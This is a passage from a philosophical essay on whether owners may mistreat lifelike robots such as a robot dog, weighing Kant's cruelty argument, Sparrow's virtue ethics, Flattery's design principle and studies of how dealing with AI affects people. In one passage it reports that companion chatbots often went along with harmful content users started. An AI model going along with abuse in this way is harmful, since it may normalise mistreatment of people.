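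Bryson's title has caused a separate dispute. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", and she insisted that nobody should be dehumanised. Birhane and van Dijk agree with her that human well-being comes first but reject the word. They argue that nobody can dehumanise a thing that was never human, so anyone who calls a robot a slave has already begun to treat it as human. Bryson later said in *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, that she regretted the title because readers took it to mean that robots could be human and we should treat them badly anyway. Others, including Prescott (2017) in *Robots are not just tools*, object to her view that robots are simply tools.

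Birhane and van Dijk argue that ethicists' debate about robot rights draws attention away from people whom existing machines harm. They hold that robots aren't the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights, a position that *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) extends with legal arguments. Their examples of harm include biased algorithms, badly paid workers who label training data, and robot vacuum cleaners that map the inside of people's homes. They also describe Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who said in 2019 that a delivery robot had blocked the ramp she needed to get off the road. They write that asking whether a ban would infringe the robot's right to use the pavement is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim".

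This is a strong reply to anyone who would weigh the delivery robot's interests against Ackerman's. It applies less to the man and his dog, since nobody has to give up anything for him to put down the bat. Birhane and van Dijk also offer little evidence that discussing robot rights makes the other problems worse. Their many examples of harm from AI systems show only that the problems are serious, which someone interested in robot rights could readily accept.

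#### Minds brutalised by ignoring apparent suffering

The remaining worry is how dismissing a machine's apparent suffering affects the people who do it. Seth appeals to Kant, who warned in his lectures on ethics about people who are cruel to animals. Seth calls it psychologically unhealthy to treat things that seem conscious as if they weren't. He doesn't present evidence that doing so makes people worse, and for robots there is so far little direct evidence either way.

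Birhane and van Dijk, two of the firmest opponents of robot rights, compare mistreating robots to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a man who was really an actor. One participant later checked the death notices in a local newspaper for fear that he had killed the man, and another had nightmares. The participants did the actor no injustice, and Birhane and van Dijk say the same about someone who treats a robot as a slave. In their view, the only possible victims are the person himself and perhaps society. They allow that society may have reasons to reject such practices even though nobody is doing them "for real".

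But the comparison with Milgram doesn't fit the man at home very well. Milgram's participants suffered because they thought they were hurting someone, whereas he thinks he is hitting a machine. Their distress also suggests that their consciences were working. If he is becoming brutalised, we would expect him to be less and less troubled by the cries, or to enjoy them more.

### Opposite advice for owners

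These worries lead to conflicting advice about how to treat a robot dog. The danger of brutalisation counts against beating it. The other two dangers give little reason not to beat it, because the man isn't giving his dog care that he might have given to a person, though Bryson might think he is wasting his time. Bryson's account gives more reason to worry about Lila's owner, who felt guilty for not playing with her robot enough. But if we advise that owner to suppress her sympathy and remember that Lila is only a machine, we encourage the attitude that Seth considers unhealthy.

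According to Seth, if we care about conscious-seeming AI, we distort our circle of moral concern, and if we don't, we risk brutalising our minds. For many robots this is too pessimistic. Most adults would neither stab a child's doll for fun nor spend an evening comforting it, and an owner could take the same attitude to a robot dog. This is harder if the manufacturer has programmed the dog to whine until somebody attends to it. The manufacturer has then forced the owner to choose between giving in, learning to ignore the whining, and switching the dog off.

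*A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* warns that measures to protect AI could encourage people to see it as conscious. If a town fined people for beating robot dogs, some residents would probably conclude that robot dogs can be hurt, and a few might become more attached to their own. The town could explain that it was only concerned about the owners' characters, but not everyone would read the explanation. This is speculation, and the effect might be small. But anyone who supports such a rule because of brutalisation should consider whether it would make the other two harms more likely.

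### Changing the robot instead

The sceptics agree much more about design, because all three harms begin with the robot seeming sentient. A manufacturer that leaves out the whimper can't use it to keep the owner paying, and the owner has no cries to answer or ignore. The manufacturer can make this change without anyone first deciding whether owners are too fond of their robots or too cruel to them.

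Suleyman wants AI companies to stop claiming that their systems are conscious or encouraging people to think so. He wants them to build AI that doesn't claim to have feelings or arouse empathy by claiming to suffer. He also suggests building in moments that break the illusion and remind users of the system's limits, "perhaps by law". Bryson wants robots not to look human where possible, and wants owners to have access to the program as well as the friendly interface. She would back up each robot's memory elsewhere and mass-produce its body, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a fire. A robot might also detect ill-treatment, report it to its owner and keep away from the abuser, all without suffering. As she notes, this assumes that the abuser isn't the owner, so it doesn't help when a man mistreats his own robot at home.

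#### Three rules compared

Flattery reaches a similar view through a different argument. He defends the claim that we should protect sentient-like robots because mistreating them may lead people to treat humans worse. But he finds it odd to use this claim to justify robot rights, because we would be introducing a new risk to humans and then legally protecting the machines that create it. Not introducing the risk would be more effective and less contentious than giving robots rights. He therefore proposes a "Minimize Sentient Appearance" principle, which says that designers should, as far as possible and other things being equal, minimise the appearance of sentience in robots that people will interact with. Kant could not have recommended this for animals, since we didn't make them and can't redesign them.

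An older, similar rule appears in the principles for robotics that Margaret Boden and colleagues published in 2017. The principles ask designers not to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and state that robots' "machine nature should be transparent". Flattery explains why this rule requires less. A robot with a see-through panel over its circuits would comply, as would one with instructions for finding such a panel, because either would let the user avoid false beliefs. But the concern in Flattery is reactions that persist when the user's beliefs are correct. For example, the owner of a robot dog that has visible circuits and whimpers can still learn to disregard whimpering.

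The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes that an AI system should not mislead users about its moral status. This rules out a machine that seems to be a moral patient but isn't, and a machine that is a moral patient but doesn't seem to be. The other two rules don't prohibit the second kind. We can see how the rules differ by applying all three to some imaginary robots.

| The robot | Boden and colleagues: make the machine nature transparent | Flattery: minimise sentient appearance | Schwitzgebel: don't mislead about moral status |
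| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unfeeling dog that whimpers convincingly and has its circuits on show | Complies | Breaks the rule, unless there is a good enough reason for the whimper | Breaks the rule if users still respond as though it could suffer |
| An unfeeling vacuum cleaner that looks like one | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| A robot that can suffer but looks and behaves like a vacuum cleaner | Complies | Complies | Breaks the rule |

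Flattery could fairly object to the last row, since he assumes for the sake of argument that robots can't feel. Schwitzgebel's rule requires much the same designs as Flattery's if we are sure of this, but it is better if we aren't, because a designer who follows Flattery's might silence a machine with a legitimate complaint.

#### What redesign can't do

Suleyman is confident that seemingly conscious AI will arise only if someone deliberately builds it, by combining capabilities such as fluent language, a long memory, an empathetic personality and apparent goals of its own. If so, companies can decide not to build it. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, told the company's magazine that his idea has merit but that the illusion can emerge unintentionally. Developers may add language, memory and empathy because each is useful, and the combination may seem conscious. Suleyman partly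 agrees, since he calls these capabilities desirable if companies handle them well.

Even if every large company behaved well, others might not. Suleyman expects that anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits will be able to build such a system. A robot dog is harder to make than a chatbot persona, but the man at home is keen to buy one, so somebody may well make the kind he wants.

No design will stop people from becoming fond of objects. Flattery mentions owners who treat their Roomba vacuums as pets, and the 1970s craze for pet rocks. He doesn't think designers have to prevent this, because his principle is about appearances of sentience that people react to involuntarily, and a rock gives no such appearance.

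### The case for lifelike robots

Flattery thinks some exceptions to his principle might be easy to justify. A robot might need sentient-like features to do some important work in healthcare. Such features might also help some people become better people. He suggests that Moxie, a robot meant to help children develop socially and emotionally, could be an early example, though he says it is too soon to judge the results.

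Care robots are the most difficult case for anyone who wants to remove the appearance of feeling. In a paper on healthcare robots, Gunkel describes two opposing responses to them. We can regard them as tools, which we don't really need to care about, or treat them as domestic companions. Bryson would choose the first and argues that most of the likely jobs don't require a humanlike machine. A robot can support a frail person, tutor a child or remind someone forgetful about lunch without looking human. In some cases, a face on a screen would be enough.

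In companion robots, by contrast, the lifelike behaviour is the useful part. If a robot cat comforts a lonely man, it presumably does so by behaving like a cat, such as by purring and pushing its head against his hand. But it doesn't follow that the robot needs every kind of lifelike behaviour. A manufacturer could keep the purring and leave out any cry of pain. This would do little to prevent attachment, since people can become attached to a robot that only ever seems pleased to see them.

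The benefits also need better evidence than the comparison with pets provides. Bryson says that isolated elderly people do better with animal companions, but the study she cites is of people who owned real pets. To learn whether a lifelike robot helps, researchers would have to compare it with something like a soft toy that doesn't move, and with more visits from other people. The second comparison matters because a nursing home might buy the robot to save on staff. The lonely person could then receive less human attention because everyone assumes that the robot is looking after him, which is a kind of diverted care that Bryson doesn't emphasise.

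The transparency rule may do least to protect some of the people a lifelike robot pet might comfort most, those with dementia. Someone who forgets being told that the pet is a machine can't use that information to correct his beliefs. His family and carers would then have to judge whether the comfort is worth the deception.

### What an argument for restricting owners would need

We can now say what is missing from the original argument. A version that reached the owner would look more like this:

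1. The robot feels nothing.
2. It seems to feel, and people go on responding to this appearance even when they know better.
3. Treating the robot in a certain way therefore does real harm to people or animals.
4. Changing the design wouldn't prevent enough of this harm, or would cost too much.
5. So there is a reason to restrict that treatment.

The words "even when they know better" matter because, if information were enough to dispel the illusion, we could label the box instead of restricting the owner. Darling's workshops make it plausible that labels often won't be enough. But the workshops show only that people react, which isn't in itself a harm. Her participants felt uncomfortable, but that isn't evidence that the exercise made them crueller.

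The harm must also come from the treatment that the rule would forbid. Not everything that Suleyman fears from seemingly conscious AI is therefore a reason to stop the man from beating his robot dog. The man isn't deluded about the dog, dependent on it or campaigning for its rights. Of the three harms, only brutalisation is a reason to restrict him, and that reason is no stronger than the evidence that brutalisation occurs.

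Whether redesign would be enough depends on the robot. The manufacturer of an ordinary toy could drop the realistic cries and lose little except some sales. But a nursing home may have a companion robot because it behaves in a lifelike way, so redesign might remove the benefit along with the risk. If ignoring or enjoying apparent pain does coarsen people, there would be more reason to stop a visitor from tormenting the nursing home's robot cat than to stop people from tormenting toys that didn't need to be so realistic. For the toys, we should first ask the manufacturer to change the design, though that would not address the robot dogs people already own, including the man's.

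Even if all of this can be shown, it is only *a* reason for a restriction. Other considerations, such as the owner's privacy and freedom, could outweigh it.

### Protection without moral consideration

If a rule of this kind did stop the man from beating his dog, the dog would be better protected than his sofa. But the argument for the rule gives the dog no moral standing, because it is not based on any interests of the dog. As Bryson says, we have obligations regarding robots but not really to them. These duties are indirect, and they protect the owner and the people he meets.

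Some philosophers object that indirect arguments for robot rights give the robot itself no moral claim. Flattery quotes John-Stewart Gordon, who calls this their "great weakness". Flattery replies that these arguments assume that robots feel nothing and so have no moral status, in which case there is no claim to overlook. Someone who thinks that robots do have moral status should dispute that assumption, and would then have a more direct reason to protect them.

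We can easily test whether a rule is for the sake of the thing it protects. Suppose the manufacturer updates the man's robot dog so that it beeps when he hits it, and nobody, including him, reacts to a beep as they would to a yelp. The reason for the restriction is gone, so he may hit the robot with his bat if he likes. But beating a real dog would be just as wrong if a vet had operated on it so that it could no longer yelp.

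## The argument that cruelty to robots makes people crueller

If ignoring or enjoying a robot's cries makes people crueller, the man at home has a reason to stop hitting his robot dog with a bat, whether or not it feels anything. Immanuel Kant used the same idea to explain why people should be kind to animals, although he thought that they owed the animals nothing.

### Kant's dog

In his lectures on ethics, which Flattery quotes, Kant describes a man who shoots his dog because it is no longer useful to him. Kant says the man fails in no duty to the dog, because it "cannot judge", though most people would say he treats the dog badly. Kant's claim follows from his view that only rationally autonomous beings have moral status. He based that status on their dignity, a value that doesn't depend on their usefulness to anyone.

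Kant still condemns the shooting. He says that it damages the humanity the man has a duty to show towards other people, and warns that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he explains that cruelty dulls our sympathy for animals in pain, and that we rely on the same sympathy in our dealings with one another. So the man has a duty concerning his dog, but he owes it to himself and to other people.

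Kant complains that the man has become more likely to treat people badly and that he has damaged something in himself that he ought to look after. The damage to himself would be a fault even if he never met another person, and it belongs with arguments about character. The first complaint is a prediction about how he will treat people, so evidence could show it to be false.

The prediction seems to miss the main reason we shouldn't hurt dogs. Suppose the man lives alone on an island and will never see anyone again. Torturing his dog would surely still be wrong because of what it does to the dog. Some of Kant's admirers agree. Flattery mentions Christine Korsgaard, who thinks Kant was wrong to deny that his own ethics supports direct duties to animals. But if a robot dog feels nothing, the argument doesn't overlook any suffering, so it may suit robots better than dogs.

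### The same argument about robots

Nearly twenty writers have defended a robot version of Kant's argument, at least to some extent, and Kate Darling is the best known of them. Flattery's formulation runs roughly as follows:

1. People who regularly mistreat sentient-like robots become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to treat humans badly.
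3. So people ought to avoid mistreating sentient-like robots.

*Flattery* takes the second premise for granted and treats the duty it states as one that other considerations can outweigh. For example, a parent who sleeps badly is more likely to snap at the children. This is a reason to get more sleep, but it may not be decisive when there is a newborn in the house.

The first premise is a claim about cause and effect. It concerns regular mistreatment, so it doesn't imply that a single kick does any harm, and it concerns most people rather than everyone. Flattery's account of how the effect would come about has four steps:

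1. The robot's behaviour sets off a moral reaction in the user, such as a reluctance to hurt it.
2. The user suppresses this reaction and carries on.
3. After enough repetition, the reaction becomes weaker.
4. The same reaction helps to keep the user from hurting people, so he becomes more likely to hurt them.

Someone can consistently believe that cruelty to dogs hardens people and that hitting machines does not. Kant's argument therefore needs separate evidence about robots before it applies to robotic companions, although Darling has written that it "logically extends" to them.

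The four steps also apply regardless of why the user hits the robot. An engineer who kicks Spot all day for his job has to suppress his reactions far more often than someone who once loses his temper with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the account is right as it stands, the engineer is in more danger of becoming cruel, which is odd.

The man with the bat may not fit the account very well either. He enjoys the beatings, so he may have little reluctance left to suppress. The danger in his case might be that he is practising his enjoyment of another creature's apparent pain and will look for more of it elsewhere. Flattery allows for this possibility, but his argument doesn't rely on it. He thinks someone who kicks stray dogs may lose some of his aversion to causing pain even if he never comes to enjoy it.

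### Objections to the argument

#### Animals suffer and robots do not

David Levy objected in 2009 that the comparison between animals and robots is unsound because animals can suffer and robots can't. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio made the same point in 2018. Flattery replies that in Kant's argument, the dog's suffering matters only because the man perceives it and has to harden himself against it. If a robot's behaviour affects him in the same way, the argument applies to the robot too.

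This reply succeeds, but it leaves the argument about robots more vulnerable than the one about animals. If beating dogs or robot dogs didn't make people any crueller, the suffering of real dogs would still be an excellent reason not to beat them, but we would need a different reason not to beat robot dogs.

#### The user knows that it is a machine

Paula Sweeney pressed a better objection in 2022, about what the user believes. We think a dog yelps because it is in pain, but we don't think this about a robot. A man who beats dogs gets used to hurting things he believes can feel, which is the habit we would fear in his dealings with people, whereas a man who beats robots gets used to hitting machines. These may be separate habits, or his habits may depend on what he believes about the thing he is hitting.

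Flattery answers that our moral reactions often depend little on our beliefs, as the complaints about the Spot video suggest. He thinks we react mainly to behaviour that looks like pain, and that we need these reactions because we have no time to deliberate about every encounter. On this account, the man has to suppress the reaction that restrains him from hurting people, even though he knows the robot dog feels nothing.

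This explains why someone might be reluctant to hit a machine. But he may overcome that reluctance by reminding himself that it is only a machine, which he can't tell himself about his neighbour. People often learn to suppress a reaction in one setting and keep it in others. A surgeon gets used to cutting people open without becoming indifferent to her patients' pain. An actor can pretend to stab a colleague on stage every night for a year without becoming more dangerous. Beating a robot dog might be like this, but we can't tell just from seeing people wince at first.

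In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, the psychologists Guingrich and Graziano argue that whether people believe AI is conscious matters more than whether it is, because seeing a mind in AI leads people to treat one another as they treat it. If they are right, a man who is certain that his robot dog feels no pain should be less affected by mistreating it than one who half believes it does. Flattery's account predicts a smaller difference between them. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same robot and telling only one group that it might be able to feel.

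#### The beating must represent harm to a person

In a 2017 paper on the rape of robots, Robert Sparrow suggested another condition, that raping a female robot could make a man more likely to rape women only if the act represents the rape of a woman. Flattery generalises this to all mistreatment, so that hitting robots changes how we treat sentient beings only if we see it as hitting a sentient being. Mistreating a robot would then not make people crueller if they took care to think of it as a machine.

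Flattery responds with a dilemma. If people unconsciously represent a living thing when they hit a lifelike robot, Sparrow's condition is met and no objection is left. If they don't, Flattery concludes that the principle is false, because people still have moral reactions to robots that they know to be machines.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because Flattery's evidence is about what people feel at the time and Sparrow's condition is about what changes their later behaviour. Perhaps everyone feels a pang on hitting a lifelike robot, but only those imagining a victim become more violent.

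The man at home would probably meet the condition anyway. He chose a robot that looks and sounds like a dog, and he would have little reason to want that if the beating had nothing to do with dogs. But then the beating represents cruelty to a dog, and the most obvious fear is that he will hurt a real one. To conclude that he will become crueller to people, we also need Kant's claim that cruelty to animals makes us hard towards each other.

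#### Protection for our own sake

Some philosophers think the argument gives the wrong kind of reason for treating robots well. Mark Coeckelbergh suspects that it conflicts with the intuition that our reasons for giving a being moral consideration should come at least partly from that being. David Gunkel objects that Darling would protect robots for our sake, which keeps humans at the centre of morality and turns others into instruments. John-Stewart Gordon similarly complains that the argument gives the robot no moral claim.

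Flattery answers all three by saying that a robot without feelings has no claim to overlook and isn't an "other" whom anyone could instrumentalise. This is right given his assumptions, but the objection is still worth remembering, because some people who are upset by the beating feel that the man is doing something terrible *to the dog*. The carry-over argument can't justify this feeling, and if they accept it, they should be willing to say that they were upset about the wrong thing.

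### Do people react to robots that they know feel nothing?

The first of Flattery's four steps is the easiest to test, and he cites several experiments that support it, including Bartneck's studies of people's reluctance to strike a robot or switch it off. In 2009, Laurel Riek and colleagues showed people videos of someone treating robots harshly, and viewers felt more empathy for humanlike robots than for ones that didn't resemble people. Seo and colleagues reported in 2015 that people tended to empathise more with a physical, humanlike robot that acted afraid of losing its memory.

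People may be reluctant to hit a robot for reasons that aren't moral, such as worry about breaking something expensive or looking foolish in front of the experimenter. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) ran an experiment with Hexbug Nanos, small toys that scuttle like insects, and found that people showed more empathy when the experimenters described the toy as having a mental life. The description didn't change the toy's price, so worries about price can't easily explain the difference.

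*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which parents were asked about children's behaviour towards robots, smart speakers and tablets. Parents felt more sympathy for the device when the child was aggressive towards it, with average ratings of 4.30 against 2.93. The effect was substantial, considering that the devices included tablets. The child's behaviour accounted for about 13% of the variation in sympathy that other factors in the analysis left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.13).

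None of this shows that people secretly believe the machines are alive. Bartneck and his colleagues sometimes wrote as if it did, but Flattery agrees with critics who think the inference is unwarranted. This helps the carry-over argument, which depends on people reacting to robots they know are machines.

Darling's Pleo workshops are weaker evidence, partly because each participant may have been reluctant to smash a toy that the others had grown fond of. Flattery thinks such cases are more than anecdotes, because so many people have reacted in the same way. He also mentions soldiers who wanted their damaged robots repaired rather than replaced, and the outpouring of sympathy in 2015 when someone dismembered hitchBOT, a simple robot that was hitchhiking across several countries. These cases suggest that the reaction is common, but they aren't evidence of what happens to people who suppress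 it.

So there is good reason to accept that many people react morally to lifelike robots despite knowing what they are. But most of the people in these studies had never shown any wish to hurt a robot, and the studies recorded their responses on one occasion. The man at home strongly wants to hurt his robot dog and does it repeatedly. We don't know whether he still reacts to the cries as Darling's participants would, or whether he ever did.

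### Does mistreatment carry over?

When Flattery defended the argument, he knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly. He added that Darling had said the same. Harris and Anthis had found little empirical research on the moral consideration of artificial beings, apart from a few psychological studies of people's attitudes.

To test this argument well, researchers would randomly assign people to three groups. Every few days for several months, one group would beat a lifelike robot, another would spend the same time treating an identical robot kindly, and the third would hit a cushion. The researchers would then compare how the groups treated people, without letting participants know what they were measuring. The cushion group is needed because hitting anything for months might make a person more aggressive, and the argument is about the robot's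 apparent suffering.

#### Recent experiments with AI

Research on chatbots and other AI systems has come closer to this than anything Flattery cites. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which contact with AI affected how participants later treated or judged people. Researchers had studied for decades how people bring habits such as politeness from human conversation to their dealings with computers. Gu and colleagues suggest that people may also carry habits from AI into their dealings with each other, which they call "norm leakage".

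The clearest experiments are in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024). Participants talked to the AI model GPT-4, but the researchers told some of them it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI were more demanding and showed less positive emotion, and afterwards they judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. Gu and colleagues report that the two studies had 1,261 participants and that the effect on these judgements was d = 0.24.

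This number means the two groups' averages differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. If the judgements follow a bell curve, a random participant from the AI group would be harsher than one from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect is small, though the conversation was short and people now have many conversations with AI.

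We can't conclude that participants got into the habit of being brusque with the AI and then became brusque with people, because the researchers varied whom participants thought they were talking to but left it to them how politely they behaved. Perhaps those in the AI group were harsher afterwards because the conversation had put them in a worse mood. A harsh opinion of someone's work is also much milder than cruelty. We would learn more about mistreatment if everyone knew they were talking to an AI and the researchers asked half of them to insult it.

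In other experiments, machines mistreat people. Harrell and Traeger had 4,171 people make over 83,000 decisions in economic games. According to Gu and colleagues, people who had played with uncooperative bots later cooperated less with humans, and playing with bots in general reduced people's empathic concern and their tendency to see things from others' point of view. Zhang and colleagues found that people whom an AI had treated unfairly became less willing to punish unrelated human wrongdoers. Longoni (2025), one of the researchers, calls this "AI-induced indifference". These results suggest that encounters with machines can affect how we treat people, but the participants were more like victims of mistreatment than people who mistreat robots.

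Kim and McGill's work suggests a different danger, which can arise without any initial mistreatment. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes their five main experiments. In one, some of the 195 online participants watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas dancing energetically, and the researchers then measured how willing participants were to mistreat human employees. Across the experiments, people who saw AI with social and emotional abilities tended to see other people as less human and became more tolerant of mistreatment of them. The effect reversed when the robot had superhuman abilities.

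If lifelike robots lower our view of people in this way, being kind to robots does not obviously protect us. The woman in Massachusetts who felt guilty for neglecting Lila might be as much at risk as the man who beats his robot dog. Kant's argument, however, implies that she would become gentler, because she keeps exercising her sympathy.

#### What happens over time

Most of these experiments measured people's behaviour shortly after a brief encounter, but the argument is about habits. Gu and colleagues discuss a four-week study of chatbot users in which those who used AI more also reported spending less time with real people. Chatbots might make people withdraw, or withdrawn people might use chatbots more. The study had no group without AI, so we can't tell which from its results. In *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, the Oxford Internet Institute describes a research project that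 is studying prolonged use, and says that little is known so far.

Abusive conversations with chatbots are common enough that any long-term effects would matter. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used an automated moderation tool to examine people's dialogues with companion chatbots. It found extremely harmful content in 26.78% of them, and users started it far more often than the chatbots did. The chatbots often went along with it. The tool's categories include sexual content as well as harassment, so some of these dialogues may not have been attacks on the chatbot. The paper warns that such patterns could normalise abuse in wider social life, but it didn't study how users behaved outside these conversations.

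Gu and colleagues have an explanation of carry-over that doesn't depend on sympathy. A chatbot answers just as helpfully when the user is rude, so the user never has to apologise or make up after a quarrel, and may begin to expect the same of people. The robot dog can likewise come back every evening to be hit, whereas a real dog might bite the man or hide from him. Gu and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and they note that some people may practise patience with AI instead. They think evidence about children is especially important, because children are still learning to be polite and to take turns.

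People often assume that mistreating robots carries over to how someone treats people. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants generally disapproved of people being rude even to a rude robot, mainly because it might be bad for other people or for the person being rude. One thought that such rudeness would become a habit if repeated often enough. These opinions aren't evidence that the effect is real.

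Others worry about the effect on people who watch. *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture* (Willing, 2025) describes a study, led by Taeshik Gong, of customers who see someone mistreat a service robot. Some witnesses responded with empathy, while others came to see the bad behaviour as normal. Gong told Willing that disrespect towards robots might make it easier to mistreat human staff, but this is his conjecture. It also wouldn't apply to a man who beats his robot when nobody is there to see it.

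The newer research makes it more plausible that dealing with machines affects how we treat each other. But in the experiments that Gu and colleagues describe, nobody varied how badly participants treated the machine, so Flattery's remark, which predates these studies, still seems to hold for mistreatment.

### Video games and animals

Without direct tests, philosophers have looked to comparisons such as violent video games, in which players attack characters they know feel nothing. Flattery accepts that researchers haven't conclusively linked such games to real violence. But the American Psychological Association's 2020 review found that playing them was associated with more aggressive behaviour, feelings and thoughts, and with less empathy and helping. Other researchers, such as Dowsett and Jackson in 2019, found no such link.

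Flattery points out that researchers could easily miss an effect on serious violence, because no ethics board would approve an experiment that gave people the means to assault someone. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of evidence, but it isn't a reason to believe in the effect. We would also expect researchers to have found nothing conclusive if games were harmless.

He also suggests that people may react more strongly to robots than to characters on a screen, because robots have bodies. BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* gives the same reason for caution. It says most players seem to keep games separate from life, but people respond so readily to physical movement that they will treat even a randomly moving stick as if it were alive.

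For this reason Flattery thinks cruelty to animals is a better comparison, and the evidence of a connection is stronger there. People who are violent towards animals are more often violent towards people too. But Sweeney, and Johnson and Verdicchio, object that this doesn't show that one kind of violence causes the other. Both might come from a trait the person already had, such as a lack of empathy.

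People who hurt animals could be much more likely to hurt people even if hurting animals made nobody crueller. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people in a town of 1,000 lack empathy. Each of them has a 40% chance of hurting animals and, independently, a 40% chance of hurting people. For everyone else, both chances are 2%. We would then expect about 28% of those who hurt animals to hurt people too, compared with about 4% of those who don't, a more than sixfold difference.

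Flattery agrees that a shared trait probably explains some cases but doubts that it explains all of them. He also thinks that someone with the trait may strengthen it by continuing to abuse animals. Both suggestions are plausible, but the correlation doesn't support them over the simpler explanation that the shared trait alone is responsible. If that explanation is right, taking away the man's robot wouldn't make his neighbour's dog any safer, though the beatings might still be a warning sign and she might be wise not to leave the dog with him.

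The comparison with animals has another weakness. People who torment animals usually know that animals can feel, so they have shown they are willing to cause real pain. Flattery thinks this makes little difference, because we react to how a creature looks and behaves. But Sweeney disputes this, so Flattery can't use the evidence about animals to answer her without assuming she is wrong.

| What the person attacks | Physically present? | Does the person think it can feel? | Evidence of carry-over to people |
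| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A character in a video game | No | No | Mixed evidence of a link with aggression, and no conclusive link with real violence |
| A real animal | Yes | Usually | A correlation with violence towards people, which a shared trait may explain |
| A lifelike robot | Yes | Usually not | No direct test in the research described here |

As the table shows, the robot dog has a body, like a real dog, but the man knows it feels nothing, as he does with a video game character. Which comparison is better depends on whether the robot's body or the man's knowledge has more influence on the kind of person he becomes, and nobody seems to know which does.

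### A harmless outlet

Beating robots might instead make people less likely to hurt anyone. BBC Science Focus considers the idea that people might do well to take out their aggression on robots that writhe and scream, since this doesn't harm a living being. If the man would otherwise beat a real dog, it is much better that he beats a robot.

This hypothesis needs evidence as much as Kant's does, and the man in Sparrow's story isn't a promising example of it, because he works himself into a rage while beating the robot rather than coming home angry and calming down by hitting it. If he only needed to hit something, a punchbag would do and cost much less. A defender of the outlet might reply that for some people only the robot's cries bring relief. But then the robots that work best as outlets would also give the most realistic practice in cruelty.

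Both hypotheses could be true of the same man. On a bad evening he might hit the robot instead of his brother, while over several years the beatings make him more callous. An experiment that measured his temper an hour later would show only the benefit. Researchers would have to follow people for much longer to find out whether the robot did more good than harm.

### What follows for the man at home

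If cruelty to robots does not make people crueller to each other, Kant's argument gives the man no duty to other people to spare his robot dog. Anyone who wanted to criticise him would have to say that the beating is a fault in itself. The same finding would hardly weaken our reasons for sparing real dogs.

A small effect would give him only a weak reason not to beat the robot. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 men like him would injure a person or an animal in a given year anyway, and that regular beatings raise this number to 11. His own risk would rise from 1% to 1.1%, the sort of increase people accept when they take a stressful job or drive home at night. He ought to take it into account, but a large benefit to him from the beatings might outweigh it. In a society with a million such owners, 1,000 more of them would injure a person or an animal each year, so a legislator might reasonably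 care more about the increase than he does.

Susan Anderson has argued for a much stricter standard. Flattery quotes her as saying that we should require respectful treatment of machines "if there is any chance" that people would otherwise behave worse towards each other. Almost any competitive sport or frustrating hobby has some chance of making people behave worse, so her standard would rule out far too much. We need some idea of how likely and how large the effect would be.

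If the effect were large, and tripled his risk to 3%, the man would have a serious duty to the people and animals around him to stop. There is currently little reason to think the effect is this large for most people, though he may not be like most people. If it were this large, the engineer who kicks Spot every day would also have a duty to stop, however little he enjoyed it, unless researchers found that a calm purpose prevents the hardening.

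## What mistreating a robot shows about a person's character

Robert Sparrow holds that cruelty to a robot can be real cruelty, and that we can criticise the person for it, even if it doesn't change how they behave later. In *Robots, rape, and representation* (2017), he does find it convincing that mistreating robots could affect later behaviour, partly because companies spend billions on advertising, which works by linking a product with pleasure. But he thinks the dispute over violent media has split people into two camps that scorn each other, so he wants an argument that doesn't have to wait for the evidence.

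He finds it in virtue ethics, a tradition that often draws on Aristotle and starts from a person's character instead of from acts or their results. A virtue ethicist who hears about the robot dog asks what sort of person would do that. The answer depends on more than behaviour, because virtues and vices consist partly of what someone thinks, feels and enjoys. Think of a colleague who congratulates you warmly on your promotion and privately hopes that you fail in the new job. He is envious even if he never lifts a finger against you. Sparrow thinks cruelty is similar, and we can set out his argument like this:

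1. Cruelty consists partly in what a person enjoys, whether or not he acts on it.
2. The man enjoys acting out the torment of a dog.
3. Enjoying this is part of what it is to be cruel.
4. So the man shows cruelty when he beats the robot, whatever he does afterwards.

This argument doesn't depend on what the robot feels or on what the man will do next. Its third step is the most doubtful, since someone could agree that cruel people enjoy suffering but deny that the man does, because the robot doesn't suffer. Sparrow also notes that character traits become apparent only over long periods, so we might misjudge the man if we saw him mistreat the robot on one evening, but probably not if he did it for a year.

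### Three cases

Sparrow gives three cases to show that many people already judge the treatment of robots in this way. One is a man who beats his lifelike robot dog.

In another, a man owns two robot butlers, one white and one black. He speaks politely to the white one and handles it gently, but he orders the black one about, swears at it and sometimes beats it viciously. Sparrow suspects that many people will call this both racist and wrong. If the man beat both butlers, we might put it down to a foul temper. But he can evidently be gentle with a machine, and the colour seems to make the difference. (We would want to check that the black robot isn't simply the one that keeps dropping the plates.)

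In *What Robots Represent and Why it Matters, with Robert Sparrow* (2018), the text of a talk, Sparrow argues that a robot has a race if people treat it as having one. He agrees that in one sense machines have no race, but on the account he uses, race is a set of social relationships and not something in the body. He says people give robots a gender in the same way. They call a robot male if you give it a shovel, and call the same robot female if you give it a mop. A robot's role as a servant matters too. Sparrow cites Louis Chude-Sokei, who argues that robots are fundamentally slaves and that slaves have historically been people of colour. A man who bullies a black robot servant is therefore acting out the familiar scene of a master abusing a slave.

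The owner may not enjoy any of this, but he shows contempt, so the case extends Sparrow's claim to vices that involve little pleasure.

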